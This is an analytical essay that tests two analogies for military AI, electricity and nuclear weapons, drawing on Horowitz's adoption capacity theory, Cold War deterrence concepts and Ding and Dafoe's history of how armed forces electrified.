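# Military AI Compared with Electricity and with Nuclear Weapons

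## The two comparisons and what is at stake between them

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for tasks such as sorting satellite images, planning the movement of supplies and steering drones. The United States, China and Russia are all investing in it and watching what the others do. No competition of this kind has yet ended, so officials and scholars use older technologies to think about where it might lead. Two comparisons have shaped the debate. One compares AI to electricity, which spread through whole economies and changed armies along with everything else. The other compares AI to nuclear weapons, and the present rivalry to the one between the United States and the Soviet Union.

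A government that believes military AI is like electricity will put its money into training, software and new ways of organising its forces, and will expect rivals to get the technology whatever it does. If it believes military AI is like nuclear weapons, it will try to build it first, keep what is needed to build it from everyone else, and perhaps later negotiate limits.

### Terms from the Cold War

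The nuclear comparison introduces the terms *arms race* and *deterrence*. In an arms race, rivals build up military strength in response to each other, faster than they otherwise would. The United States had a few hundred nuclear warheads in 1950 and more than 30,000 by the mid-1960s, and the Soviet Union eventually built an even larger stockpile. Deterrence means preventing an action by making an adversary expect to lose more than it would gain. For example, American presidents, unsure that NATO's armies could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, threatened to respond to one with nuclear weapons.

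Such a threat does little to deter an enemy that can destroy the weapons behind it. *Second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, is therefore important, and the United States strengthened its own from 1960 by hiding missiles on submarines at sea. *Mutual assured destruction* is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even if the other strikes first. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a think-tank commentary, dates its restraining effect on the great powers to the late 1950s. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary for most of the 1960s, held that after a Soviet first strike, the surviving American forces should still be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry.

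*Strategic stability* is a situation in which no side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. Washington and Moscow agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences partly to preserve it, since a state that could shoot down the missiles its enemy had left after a first strike might see an advantage in attacking. But Trinkunas and Lin (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cite the historian Francis Gavin's point that the United States never truly accepted that enemy weapons should deter it, and that its war planners kept looking for ways to win.

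*Brinkmanship* is coercion by deliberately raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. The strategist Thomas Schelling wrote the classic analysis of it. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put warships around Cuba and nuclear forces on alert, and each day of deadlock added to the danger for both countries. Neither leader could control all of that danger. Trinkunas and Lin retell, from Scott Sagan's book *The Limits of Safety*, how a bear broke into a base near Duluth, Minnesota, during the crisis and set off alerts across the region. At Volk airfield in Wisconsin, the alarm that meant war sounded by mistake, and an officer caught the error before nuclear-armed interceptors took off.

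*Proliferation* is the spread of a military capability to more states or groups, as when the Soviet Union ended the American monopoly on the bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952. Greitens (2026), in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability*, counts nine nuclear powers today. *Arms control* means agreed limits on weapons or their use, including informal ones. In a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union abolished a whole class of land-based missiles and let each other's inspectors check. Nuclear arms control is now in poor condition, which weakens it as a model for AI. Greitens describes the collapse of the traditional arms control frameworks, and Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns of a more dangerous era as the United States, China and Russia all seek to upgrade their arsenals.

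### Two sets of predictions

Electricity is the standard example of a *general-purpose technology*, one that keeps improving, finds uses across most sectors, and delivers its full benefits only when other things change to fit it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who has developed the military version of this comparison most fully, calls AI an enabling technology because it improves many other technologies and is not itself a weapon. If he is right, companies will develop most of it and sell it widely. Many states will have it, though some armies will use it far better than others, and advantage will build up over years without a single decisive moment. On this view, a treaty limiting AI as such would make little sense, just as a treaty limiting electric motors would.

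If military AI is like nuclear weapons, a few states reach a recognisable threshold at great expense. The first to cross it gains a frightening but temporary advantage, and its rivals rush to catch up or consider a preventive attack. Once two states have the capability, fear of retaliation restrains both and gives them a reason to talk.

| | If AI is like electricity | If AI is like nuclear weapons |
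|---|---|---|
| Stability | Power shifts gradually towards states that reorganise around AI; no single moment forces a rival to act | Dangerous until both sides have the capability; afterwards, fear of retaliation holds them back |
| Proliferation | Wide and hard to stop, but armies differ greatly in how well they use what they buy | Slow and confined to a few states, as long as the holders guard the scarce ingredients |
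| Value of arms control | Low for AI as a whole; some value for particular weapons and uses | High, because the parties are few, the weapons are countable and all of them fear the same catastrophe |

The comparison with nuclear weapons can support opposite policies, because the United States raced to build a bomb from 1942 to 1945 and negotiated over limits from the 1960s onwards. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy* recommends copying the Cold War agreements and explicitly rejects the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, as a precedent. Others, including Dodge and Hochberg (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, want to race without negotiating limits.

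### Who has used the comparisons, and for what

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted an arms race, as with nuclear weapons, but not one limited to a few owners. AI and robotics researchers released the letter in July 2015, and it has since collected more than 34,000 signatures. The signatories warned that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major power pushed ahead with weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. They expected these weapons to spread widely because they need no costly or scarce raw materials. The weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", they argued, cheap to mass-produce and sooner or later sold on the black market. The signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and cited as precedents the agreements on chemical and biological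 weapons, on nuclear weapons in space and on blinding lasers.

The electricity comparison owes much of its popularity to the computer scientist Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, who used it to describe AI's effect on industry. In a talk at Stanford's business school reported by Lynch (2017), he said that just as electricity had transformed almost everything a century earlier, he had a hard time thinking of an industry that AI would not transform. He gave the comparison substance by explaining what was holding companies back. They lacked data and, even more, skilled people, because each business had to fit AI to its own work and could not just download a package and apply it. Ng thought AI was "extremely limited" compared with human intelligence, and he told his audience to worry about jobs rather than killer robots, which he considered about as pressing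 as overpopulation on Mars.

Six months later Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever led in AI would "become the ruler of the world". Writers on the subject often quote the line, usually as a declaration of a race, and Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) opens with it. Meyer's *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (2017) gave the rest of what he said, which was that a monopoly for anyone would be "strongly undesirable" and that Russia, if it led, would share its know-how with the whole world as it shared its nuclear technologies. Whether or not the offer was sincere, Putin had civilian nuclear exports in mind as well as a contest for supremacy.

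Calls for a crash AI programme were common before ChatGPT. Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, found them "thick on the ground" soon after DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a $2 billion investment in AI. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought a much larger public into the argument, and Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, describe technologists and bureaucrats scrambling for ways to understand the technology. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI both looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, as a guide for governing AI.

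In Washington the racing side prevailed. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence. The commission, which Congress set up in 2000, defined such intelligence as AI at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and better than the sharpest human minds at every task. All twelve members voted for the report. The comparison with the Manhattan Project mostly meant money and urgency. The commission proposed multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for the AI supply chain, the top priority in the system that puts Pentagon orders ahead of a supplier's other customers.

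On 28 February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, announced "Manhattan Project 2" at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the original project had enriched uranium. WPLN's *We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2* quotes him saying it was "critical, just like Manhattan Project 1, that the United States wins this race". The occasion better suited the comparison with electricity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit* reports that Wright visited on the day of a "1,000 Scientists AI Jam Session", at which researchers from nine national laboratories tried out models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own fields. General-purpose technologies come into use this way, as people with other jobs work out what the technology can do for them.

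Some people who talk of a race with China are sincere, but others, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, want government contracts, looser regulation and investment returns. Their motives don't make the comparison wrong, but they are a reason to check it, since people who profit from a conclusion rarely check it themselves.

### What the Manhattan Project framing distorts

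Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear nonproliferation, thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons has become the dominant one and is misdirecting American AI policy. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) focuses on three parts of the comparison that earlier critics had examined too little: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She argues that analysing them reveals the real security risks of the most advanced AI and the need to give the US government space and time to deal with them. But a crash programme is designed to save time. The organisers of the Manhattan Project built several uranium-enrichment systems at once because waiting to learn which worked best would have delayed them by months. A government that adopts their mindset will treat a pause for safeguards as lost time.

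Gibbons points out that an American president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch, while the heads of a few companies decide which advanced AI models to release. The harm from AI comes later and indirectly, when other people use the models maliciously. She finds the nuclear comparison helpful as a warning against leaving so much to one person. But, drawing on two other critics, she argues that it has no counterpart to the public release of a capability that anyone may use and improve. The Manhattan Project delivered a few bombs to a single customer, so a policy modelled on it offers little guidance on what happens after a product launch.

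Other critics object to the idea that the AI race has a finish line. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) argues that AI, unlike a bomb or a moon landing, is not a discrete project with a clear endpoint, and that the gains lie in getting useful tools into classrooms, factories and armed forces. Even the bomb was less of a finish than the race framing implies, because the American monopoly lasted only four years, as the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes. The scientists who built the bomb believed they were racing Hitler, but Germany was never close to having one. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay drawing on the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg, compares that error with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead.

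These objections weaken the case for the Manhattan Project as a policy template more than they weaken the nuclear comparison as a whole. Deterrence and arms control came later, under different conditions, and could in principle apply to AI even if the crash programme does not.

### How to test an analogy

An argument from analogy predicts that a new case will lead to the same result as an earlier case it resembles. The prediction is justified only if the two cases share the feature that *produced* the earlier result. Other resemblances don't support it, however many there are. One striking resemblance is that physicists warned the public about the bomb and AI researchers have warned the public about AI, but the physicists' warnings did not determine how many countries got the bomb.

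Nuclear weapons spread slowly in large part because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which their holders can keep from others. Such an ingredient is an *excludable input*. The nuclear comparison's prediction about proliferation therefore depends on whether military AI also has an excludable input. The signatories of the 2015 letter used this reasoning when they said that autonomous weapons need no scarce raw materials. Their choice of precedents was consistent with it, since nerve gas does not require uranium either.

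Each row of the table needs its own test. AI Frontiers calls it conceptually flawed to build AI policy on the nuclear analogy, above all because AI is a general-purpose technology. This is a good objection to copying nuclear export controls wholesale, but it doesn't settle whether the analogy holds for deterrence, which came from each side's ability to answer an attack with unbearable damage. Factories were slow to gain from electricity because owners had to rearrange the work around it, so the electricity comparison supports a prediction of slow military gains from AI only if armies must also rearrange their work.

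This is also why counting similarities is a poor method. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, which compares AI with electricity, nuclear fission and five other things, concludes that no precedent would match AI closely across more than fifty dimensions relevant to governance. That is surely true, but a prediction may need only one or two of those dimensions. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, raises the subtler worry that people reach for histories that end well. The nuclear arms race is comforting because somebody managed it. But it is only one case, and the example of the officer at Volk airfield suggests that its outcome may have depended heavily on luck.

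### Three things called "military AI"

Much of the disagreement arises because people mean different things by AI. Most often they mean AI used in ordinary military work, for which electricity is the natural comparison. The Pentagon's AI effort goes mainly into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and back-office functions, according to an interview in War on the Rocks, a national security website, and it has used AI for analysis and planning in operations in Iran. Autonomous weapons also belong in this group, but they fit the comparison less well because they are weapons and a state could ban them without giving up the underlying technology.

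A second meaning of military AI is AI used in nuclear forces, for early warning, communications, or finding an enemy's missiles and submarines. These uses involve nuclear weapons directly, so terms such as "second strike" and "stability" apply literally rather than by analogy. Trinkunas and Lin fear that AI-assisted surveillance, combined with precise conventional weapons, could put even well-hidden retaliatory forces at some additional risk. They also see benefits, such as better sifting of information in a crisis. Governments already treat this use separately, and in November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

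The third is a future *superintelligence*, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* notes that experts and officials regularly compare its possible arrival with the birth of nuclear weapons, from the Manhattan Project to the brief American monopoly. The commission's 2024 definition of its goal comes close to this meaning, and so does the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. If superintelligence brought a sudden and decisive lead, gradual electrification would be a bad guide to it. Whether it would is disputed, and there is no historical evidence to settle the question because the technology does not yet exist. Ng in 2017 and the commission in 2024 were hardly contradicting each other, since he was describing software that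 companies had trouble fitting to their business and the commissioners wanted a machine that could outthink everyone.

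## Horowitz's argument that AI is an enabling technology

Andrew Ng compared AI to electricity to explain to businesses how it would affect them. In 2018 Michael Horowitz cited this comparison and based an argument about military power on it. His article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, begins by sorting technologies by their intended purpose. The telegraph and the telephone connect people who are far apart, railways and bicycles move people, and munitions such as bullets and missiles damage a target. Electricity fits none of these groups because it has no single purpose and many other technologies depend on it. Horowitz calls this kind of technology an enabling technology, and he describes AI as "the ultimate enabler".

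Horowitz was correcting the way people in American defence circles sometimes made AI sound like a munition when they discussed the "Third Offset", a Pentagon initiative to preserve American military superiority through new technology. His example of the MQ-9 Reaper, an armed American drone, helps to show the mistake. A pilot at a distant base flies the Reaper and decides when it fires. If an algorithm flew it instead, only the software would differ, and the missiles would still do the damage.

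### What armed forces can do with AI

Horowitz lists three military uses for AI: directing machines, interpreting information, and command and control. Directing machines means letting a drone, tank or ship act without human supervision, or coordinating a swarm of them. Interpreting information includes Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to automate the analysis of drone video. Its basic task is to identify and label images quickly, as software does when it tags holiday photos. In command and control, several systems together would analyse large amounts of data, forecast how a battle might go, and either advise a commander or act on the forecast themselves.

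Only one use of AI, directing machines, produces anything that looks like a weapon. The uses also differ in how much they disrupt an organisation, which matters more to Horowitz's argument than the technical details. Maven speeds up a job that analysts already do and threatens nobody's career. Swarms of cheap drones could make a small fleet of expensive crewed aircraft look like a poor purchase, which an air force run by fighter pilots would not welcome. Software for managing battles would require new specialisms, training and promotion rules.

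### The Royal Navy's aircraft carrier

Political scientists such as Barry Posen and Stephen Rosen had already found that new technology rarely shifts the balance of power by itself, and that much more depends on how armed forces use it. Horowitz's main example is the aircraft carrier, which the Royal Navy invented in 1918. The Royal Navy was the world's best at fighting with battleships, and it saw the carrier mostly as a way to launch spotter planes to support them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship. They worked out that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with its own striking power, and using it that way transformed naval warfare.

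Even when a navy knew the best way to use carriers, it was very hard to learn to launch and recover aircraft at sea while coordinating with the rest of the fleet. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate carriers this way and failed. China had been working on it for two decades when Horowitz wrote and was only starting to become competent. Horowitz feared that the United States, like the Royal Navy, might invent a technology that others used better.

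One well-chosen case proves only that an inventor can lose its lead, but Horowitz gives others. In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but Prussia was the first to combine them to project power rapidly. In 1940, Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany had a new way of fighting with them and defeated France.

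Horowitz writes in an endnote that nuclear weapons arguably don't follow this pattern because of their unique destructive power. A state with a few bombs and a mediocre army is still very dangerous to attack. The disagreement over the two comparisons is therefore partly about whether AI could ever become so powerful that skill in using it hardly mattered.

### Adoption capacity theory

To make predictions from his examples, Horowitz used a theory from his earlier book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. According to the theory, how quickly an innovation spreads and which states gain from it depend partly on *adoption capacity*, the money and organisational change that a military needs to use the innovation well.

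In the theory, the financial barrier to adopting a military technology depends first on the unit cost of the hardware. Few countries can afford a large aircraft carrier, so few have one. AI is hard to place on this scale because a finished algorithm is software, which people can copy cheaply and run on modest machines, but training an advanced one takes a great deal of computing power. The barrier also depends on whether the technology has commercial origins. Stealth aircraft technology has no civilian market and has spread slowly, whereas railways spread quickly in the nineteenth century because merchants wanted to ship goods, and no country could keep an advantage in them for long.

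The theory considers organisational resistance, which depends on whether an innovation changes what a force believes its main job to be or lowers the standing of its elite. Horowitz blames this kind of resistance for the US Navy's decision not to fund an armed successor to the X-47B, an experimental drone that could take off from and land on a carrier autonomously. The Navy instead bought the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed aircraft in the air. Horowitz suggests that people might one day see that decision as an early sign of American decline.

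High costs favour the rich states that already lead. Organisational demands can hurt them, because a force that believes it is ahead struggles to justify change. Horowitz also asks how a technology alters fighting once both sides have it. The machine gun helped attackers when only they had it, but once both sides had it, along with barbed wire, the result was the trench stalemate of the First World War.

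The theory has limits as a guide to AI. Horowitz designed it for major military innovations, and in 2018 he thought that no military use of AI yet counted as one. The theory also risks circular reasoning, because it is hard to measure whether an organisation can adopt something until it has tried. Horowitz acknowledges this problem in explanations based on military culture. If the only evidence that a navy lacked adoption capacity is that it failed to adopt, the theory can't be proved wrong. Cost and commercial origin are more reliable guides, since an observer can check both in advance.

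### Two scenarios

Horowitz thought the speed at which military AI spread would depend heavily on whether its important uses grew out of commercial AI. Nobody could know that in 2018, so he described what would follow in either case rather than predicting the speed.

If companies sell AI technology abroad, competitors copy it, and developers give some of it away, as Google did with its machine-learning software TensorFlow in 2015, then firms in Brazil, Germany, Japan or Singapore could become leaders or follow close behind. *First-mover advantage*, the gain that a state keeps from adopting a technology before its rivals, would be small, because the rivals would soon have something about as good. Horowitz expected armies would then compete on how many machines they had and how well they organised and trained to use them. He thought this contest would resemble the one over steel, chemicals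 and electricity in the late nineteenth century, which involved many countries and their companies, more than the race to the moon, which involved two governments and one goal.

The most important military uses of AI could turn out to have no civilian equivalent. Few businesses need software that coordinates a battle at machine speed, and even image recognition needs extra protection in the field, where an enemy will try to hack it or feed it false signals. In that case, rivals would have to steal such systems, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb, or reconstruct them from what they could observe. The United States, China and Russia would gain a lead over other countries, although one of the three could still overtake another. Very expensive computing could have a similar effect, because only the wealthiest companies and countries could afford it.

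Horowitz's classification of AI as an enabling technology does not establish that military AI will spread widely, which is what most people take the electricity comparison to predict. Military AI would still be an enabling technology if only three armies had it. Predicting wide spread also requires an assumption about where the technology comes from and what it costs, and the 2018 article leaves that open.

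Both scenarios concern *narrow AI*, meaning systems that do one constrained task. Horowitz's example is AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at the board game Go. He put artificial general intelligence outside the scope of the article. He wrote briefly that it would give the competition an end point if whoever developed it first could lock in economic or military leadership, but he thought such a large and sudden lead unlikely.

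### The sharper version of 2025

In June 2025, Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, made the case more bluntly in AI Frontiers. They argued against plans to govern AI on the model of nuclear non-proliferation and named three differences between the technologies.

AI has a much wider *scope* than nuclear technology. Nuclear fission has peaceful uses, but nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the bomb is the application that matters most in international politics. Horowitz and Kahn expect AI to be used most often in commerce and in military tools other than weapons, such as those that help officers make decisions.

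AI also has no *excludable input* like enriched uranium or plutonium. Advanced computer chips come closest, and a handful of firms dominate their production, but Horowitz and Kahn expect that dominance to be temporary. Horowitz took a weaker position in 2018, when he allowed that the cost of computing might keep the best AI in a few hands. The stronger position depends on how well chip controls work in practice.

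The last difference is that the strategic value of AI is *continuous*, while that of nuclear weapons is *binary*. A state either has the bomb or doesn't, and having even an old, crude one changes how other states treat that state. Horowitz and Kahn cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow, which followed years of worry that Iran might get the bomb. The value of AI depends on how well it performs, and merely having it confers no such status, any more than having combustion engines does.

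The contrast is real but overstated. If possessing nuclear weapons were all that mattered, the superpowers would have had no reason to keep competing for more warheads during the Cold War. A chart in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) makes a better distinction by listing "advantages that don't plateau" as something only AI has. After the first few thousand warheads, another thousand adds very little, whereas further improvements in AI models may continue to be worth having.

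Some nuclear lessons may apply to AI despite all three differences. For example, a lesson about how scientists and governments dealt with each other in the first years of a dangerous technology may not depend on uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw nuclear lessons for AI and finds that researchers apply them to four kinds of problem, including early development and governance.

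Horowitz and Kahn concede that a breakthrough to superintelligence might have a binary effect, if it gave its creator a lasting first-mover advantage. But they call the concept ambiguous and unproven, and they add that AI has strategic value well before that point, so acquiring AI would still differ from acquiring the bomb. This last argument is weak, because explosives also had plenty of military value before 1945, and the atomic bomb was still a threshold. The Modern War Institute gives a better reason to doubt the nuclear comparison here when it questions whether rivals could see the threshold. American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test from its radioactive dust, but a newly trained model leaves no such trace.

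### Weapons made with AI

Horowitz and Kahn write that AI is not a weapon. They acknowledge that armed forces may build it into weapons, such as drones that pick their own targets, but they treat it as a component, much as an electric motor is a component of a torpedo.

This answer is persuasive for drones, because a drone without the software is still an aircraft with an explosive. It is less persuasive for cyberattacks, in which software does the damage. A model that finds flaws in an enemy's network and exploits them is closer to a munition than anything Horowitz discussed in 2018. Defenders can use the same model to find and repair the flaws first, so it is still general-purpose, but calling it "not a weapon at all" goes too far.

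If AI is not a weapon because it has so many other uses, then nuclear fission is not a weapon either, and critics of the nuclear comparison have been comparing a whole technology with a single application of another. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, distinguish between nuclear technology's applications in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it, like electricity and the internet, as a technology that may transform societies but that people can control and will take decades to absorb. For accidents involving otherwise harmless AI products, they say, the right comparison is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons but not the power stations. An unsafe reactor mainly endangers the country that allowed it, and in many countries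 the public turned against nuclear power. Narayanan and Kapoor see no straightforward reason for governments to compete by neglecting the safety of AI either.

The essay explicitly leaves military AI out of its analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, while acknowledging that it is an area of concern. The essay is therefore not evidence against a *military* AI race, but its reasoning suggests looking at armies' incentives. An army whose drones fire on its own troops suffers from the mistake, so it has a motive to be careful. But an army that fears losing a war may accept that risk to get a weapon sooner, and no electricity company ever had such a strong reason to hurry.

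### From narrow systems to general models

A single leading model in 2026 can write code, translate messages and draft a plan for moving supplies, so an argument about narrow systems like AlphaGo may no longer apply. In one respect this breadth helps Horowitz's argument, because a model that does many jobs is a better example of a general-purpose technology than a program that plays Go. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) similarly expect the most significant effects to come from the ways AI strengthens or threatens the main functions of statecraft, including projecting force, building up national resources and understanding a changing situation.

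Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, still calls AI general-purpose and still confines himself to algorithms for specific tasks. He describes leadership in technology as "less than half the battle" for military power. In an interview about the article, the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, he gave a practical reason for thinking about particular uses. He said a chatbot trained on the internet will not help anyone identify a Russian missile launch faster, because that job needs specialised data. He can imagine AI in every military system within a decade, but each use would need its own choice of data and algorithm. Ng told businesses much the same thing in 2017.

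Horowitz sets aside artificial general intelligence, which he defines as AI that can follow broad instructions and design its own algorithms to solve new problems. This restriction is becoming hard to maintain because AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions towards a goal, already do some of this. Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) expects armed forces to adopt agents over the next few years for work ranging from logistics and maintenance to offensive cyber operations. To show how much experts disagree about the pace of progress, Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average researcher thought AI would need about forty-five years to do mathematical research, an estimate that has already proved far too long.

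AI agents could also weaken adoption capacity theory, which treats organisational change as the limiting factor. Agents may be able to do some of the work of that change, such as writing software to connect old systems or helping to train staff, but they can't promote officers or cancel a fighter programme. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) still argues that the American gap in adapting to military AI is institutional rather than technological. So far, better models have not removed the obstacle that Horowitz described.

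### Fast adoption and misuse

The comparison with electricity may lead people to conclude that AI's effects will be slow, and Narayanan and Kapoor give them some reason to. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station. The gains came once owners had redesigned their factories around production lines.

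Armed forces already use AI. According to Foreign Policy, the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to synthesise intelligence, help rank targets and draw up strike plans. The same article mentions operations in Ukraine, Gaza and Venezuela. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, a February 2026 commentary, Horowitz himself describes armed forces around the world as rapidly adopting AI.

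This is consistent with his theory. Planning strikes with AI resembles Project Maven because in both cases staff do a familiar job faster and no senior officer loses standing. The theory predicts delays in adoption where AI would displace people or equipment that the organisation values, as drone swarms might. But a change that is easy for an organisation can still have a large effect on a war, because a tool can help an air force hit thousands of targets without altering its structure.

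Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in a second essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that general-purpose technologies can also do harm. Their forecast of slow economic effects assumes that organisations take years to change how they work, but they note that an attacker can do harm without such changes. AI also has no bottleneck like enriched uranium, so governments can't expect to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for long. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather governments used that time to build defences, such as by finding flaws in the computer systems of hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

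Horowitz and Kahn also take seriously the risk that AI will help unskilled people to build weapons of mass destruction, although they think it may turn out to be hypothetical. They argue in AI Frontiers that AI is only one of several things that make such weapons easier to acquire. Another is having more people with physics doctorates, and nobody regulates degrees as if they were weapons. The comparison is poor because a physicist takes years to train, while the same article stresses how easily people can copy technical knowledge and trained models. Adoption capacity theory is about which armed forces will grow stronger by using AI, so it is of little help in assessing a small group that has a copied model and no army to reorganise.

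## How electricity changed armed forces

Horowitz relied on the comparison with electricity, but he drew his historical evidence mostly from aircraft carriers, railways and tanks. In *Engines of power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied electricity itself. Ding is a political scientist at George Washington University, and Dafoe works on governance at Google's AI company DeepMind. They found very little earlier scholarship on military electrification. They traced how armies and navies electrified from the mid-nineteenth century to the end of the First World War and asked which forces gained most.

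### Three criteria and three predictions

Economists call a technology general-purpose if it keeps improving, is used across many sectors, and brings its full benefits only after related technologies change. Factory owners, for example, could put an electric motor on each machine only after toolmakers had improved the machines. Engineers keep improving aircraft engines too, but these don't qualify because they do only a few jobs. Ding and Dafoe point out that people speak of the computerisation of an army but have no such word for aircraft engines.

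Ding and Dafoe treated the branches of a military as economists treat the sectors of an economy. They predicted that a general-purpose technology would strengthen armed forces through many separate applications rather than mainly through one new weapon. It would also help indirectly, by making a country's industry more productive. Its largest effects would take decades, because the forces would need new skills, equipment and ways of organising. They contrast this with nuclear fission, whose military uses they reduce to nuclear weapons. This leaves out the reactors that drive submarines, but the list is short even with them included.

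As Ding and Dafoe acknowledge, an army's units differ from companies in that they share one main source of money and their effectiveness is much harder to measure. A company that is slow to adopt a useful technology loses customers to its rivals, but a slow unit may therefore not find out that it is slow until a war starts.

### Death rays and searchlights

People who tried to predict electrical warfare mostly imagined weapons. Published predictions included engines that would deliver electric shocks on the battlefield (1889) and rays of destruction (1896). The inventor of the Gatling gun thought a powerful electrical weapon would bring world peace. In 1911 *Technical World* magazine described a war in 1950 in which invisible currents blew up ammunition stores and guns were as obsolete as the bow and arrow.

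Armed forces used electricity for searchlights that protected harbours and forts from night attacks, for circuits that fired naval guns, and above all for telephones and wireless. Russian forces jammed the radios of Japanese battleships in 1904, the first use of electronic warfare in combat. In the First World War, British radio intelligence tracked German submarines so well that many considered it the most important factor in defeating them. British codebreakers also read the Zimmermann telegram, in which Germany offered Mexico an alliance against the United States.

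The dreadnought, a new type of battleship and the most famous weapon of the period, owed much of its power to electricity. Electrical communications and range finders let its officers control its many heavy guns from one place and hit targets at long range.

Ding and Dafoe think that people who write about killer robots are repeating the mistake of 1911. Ding and Dafoe expect AI to matter more in communications, intelligence, logistics and decision support. The United States has used AI against Iran mainly for intelligence and planning, which fits that expectation. But drones that can steer themselves to a target already exist, while nobody ever built a working death ray, so the failed forecasts are weaker evidence against the importance of autonomous weapons than they first appear.

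### Factories and bombers

Electric motors let factory owners standardise their work and expand their plants, which made mass production possible. Governments soon saw its military value. In the First World War, the US War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in important industrial centres so that war plants would have enough. In the Second World War, Allied planners made German electricity one of their highest bombing priorities. American industry built more than 250,000 aircraft during that war, more than Britain and Germany combined.

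Electricity alone doesn't explain how the United States built those aircraft. The United States also had a larger population than either country, plenty of oil, and factories that enemy bombers couldn't reach, and German factories had electric motors too. Michael Beckley's work gives Ding and Dafoe broader support. He analysed hundreds of battles and wars from 1898 to 1987 and found that countries with more productive economies fought more effectively. Electricity therefore probably helped armed forces by making industry more productive, though nobody has measured how much.

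If AI affects armed forces the way electricity did, some of its military effect will come from civilian factories that use it to make missiles, ships or vehicles faster, so an army could gain a great deal from AI it never operates. People who discuss military AI rarely consider this.

### Counting the delay

American factories took about four decades, until the 1920s, to adopt electricity widely, and armed forces were also slow to adopt it. Ding and Dafoe date several military applications, and their dates for the submarine can be compared with the factory timeline.

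| Innovation | First in service | In wide use |
|---|---|---|
| Electric firing of naval guns | Early 1870s (Britain) | Half the British battle fleet by 1914 |
| Naval wireless | 1900 (Britain) | 1914 (Britain) |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | 1938 (Germany) |
| Submarine | 1900 (United States) | 1913 (all leading navies) |

Some of the delay came from people protecting their position. The US Navy could have started using radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers thought it threatened their authority aboard ship. Before radio, captains out of sight of land could make their own decisions without an admiral interfering.

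Skilled people were also scarce. In the years before 1914, the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants about $40 a month, when civilians with similar skills could make about $100. The Army also differed from industry in its technical standards. In the 1890s it preferred direct current for its coastal forts, although civilian industry was moving to alternating current. Maintaining separate power systems became expensive, and the Army eventually adopted the commercial standard.

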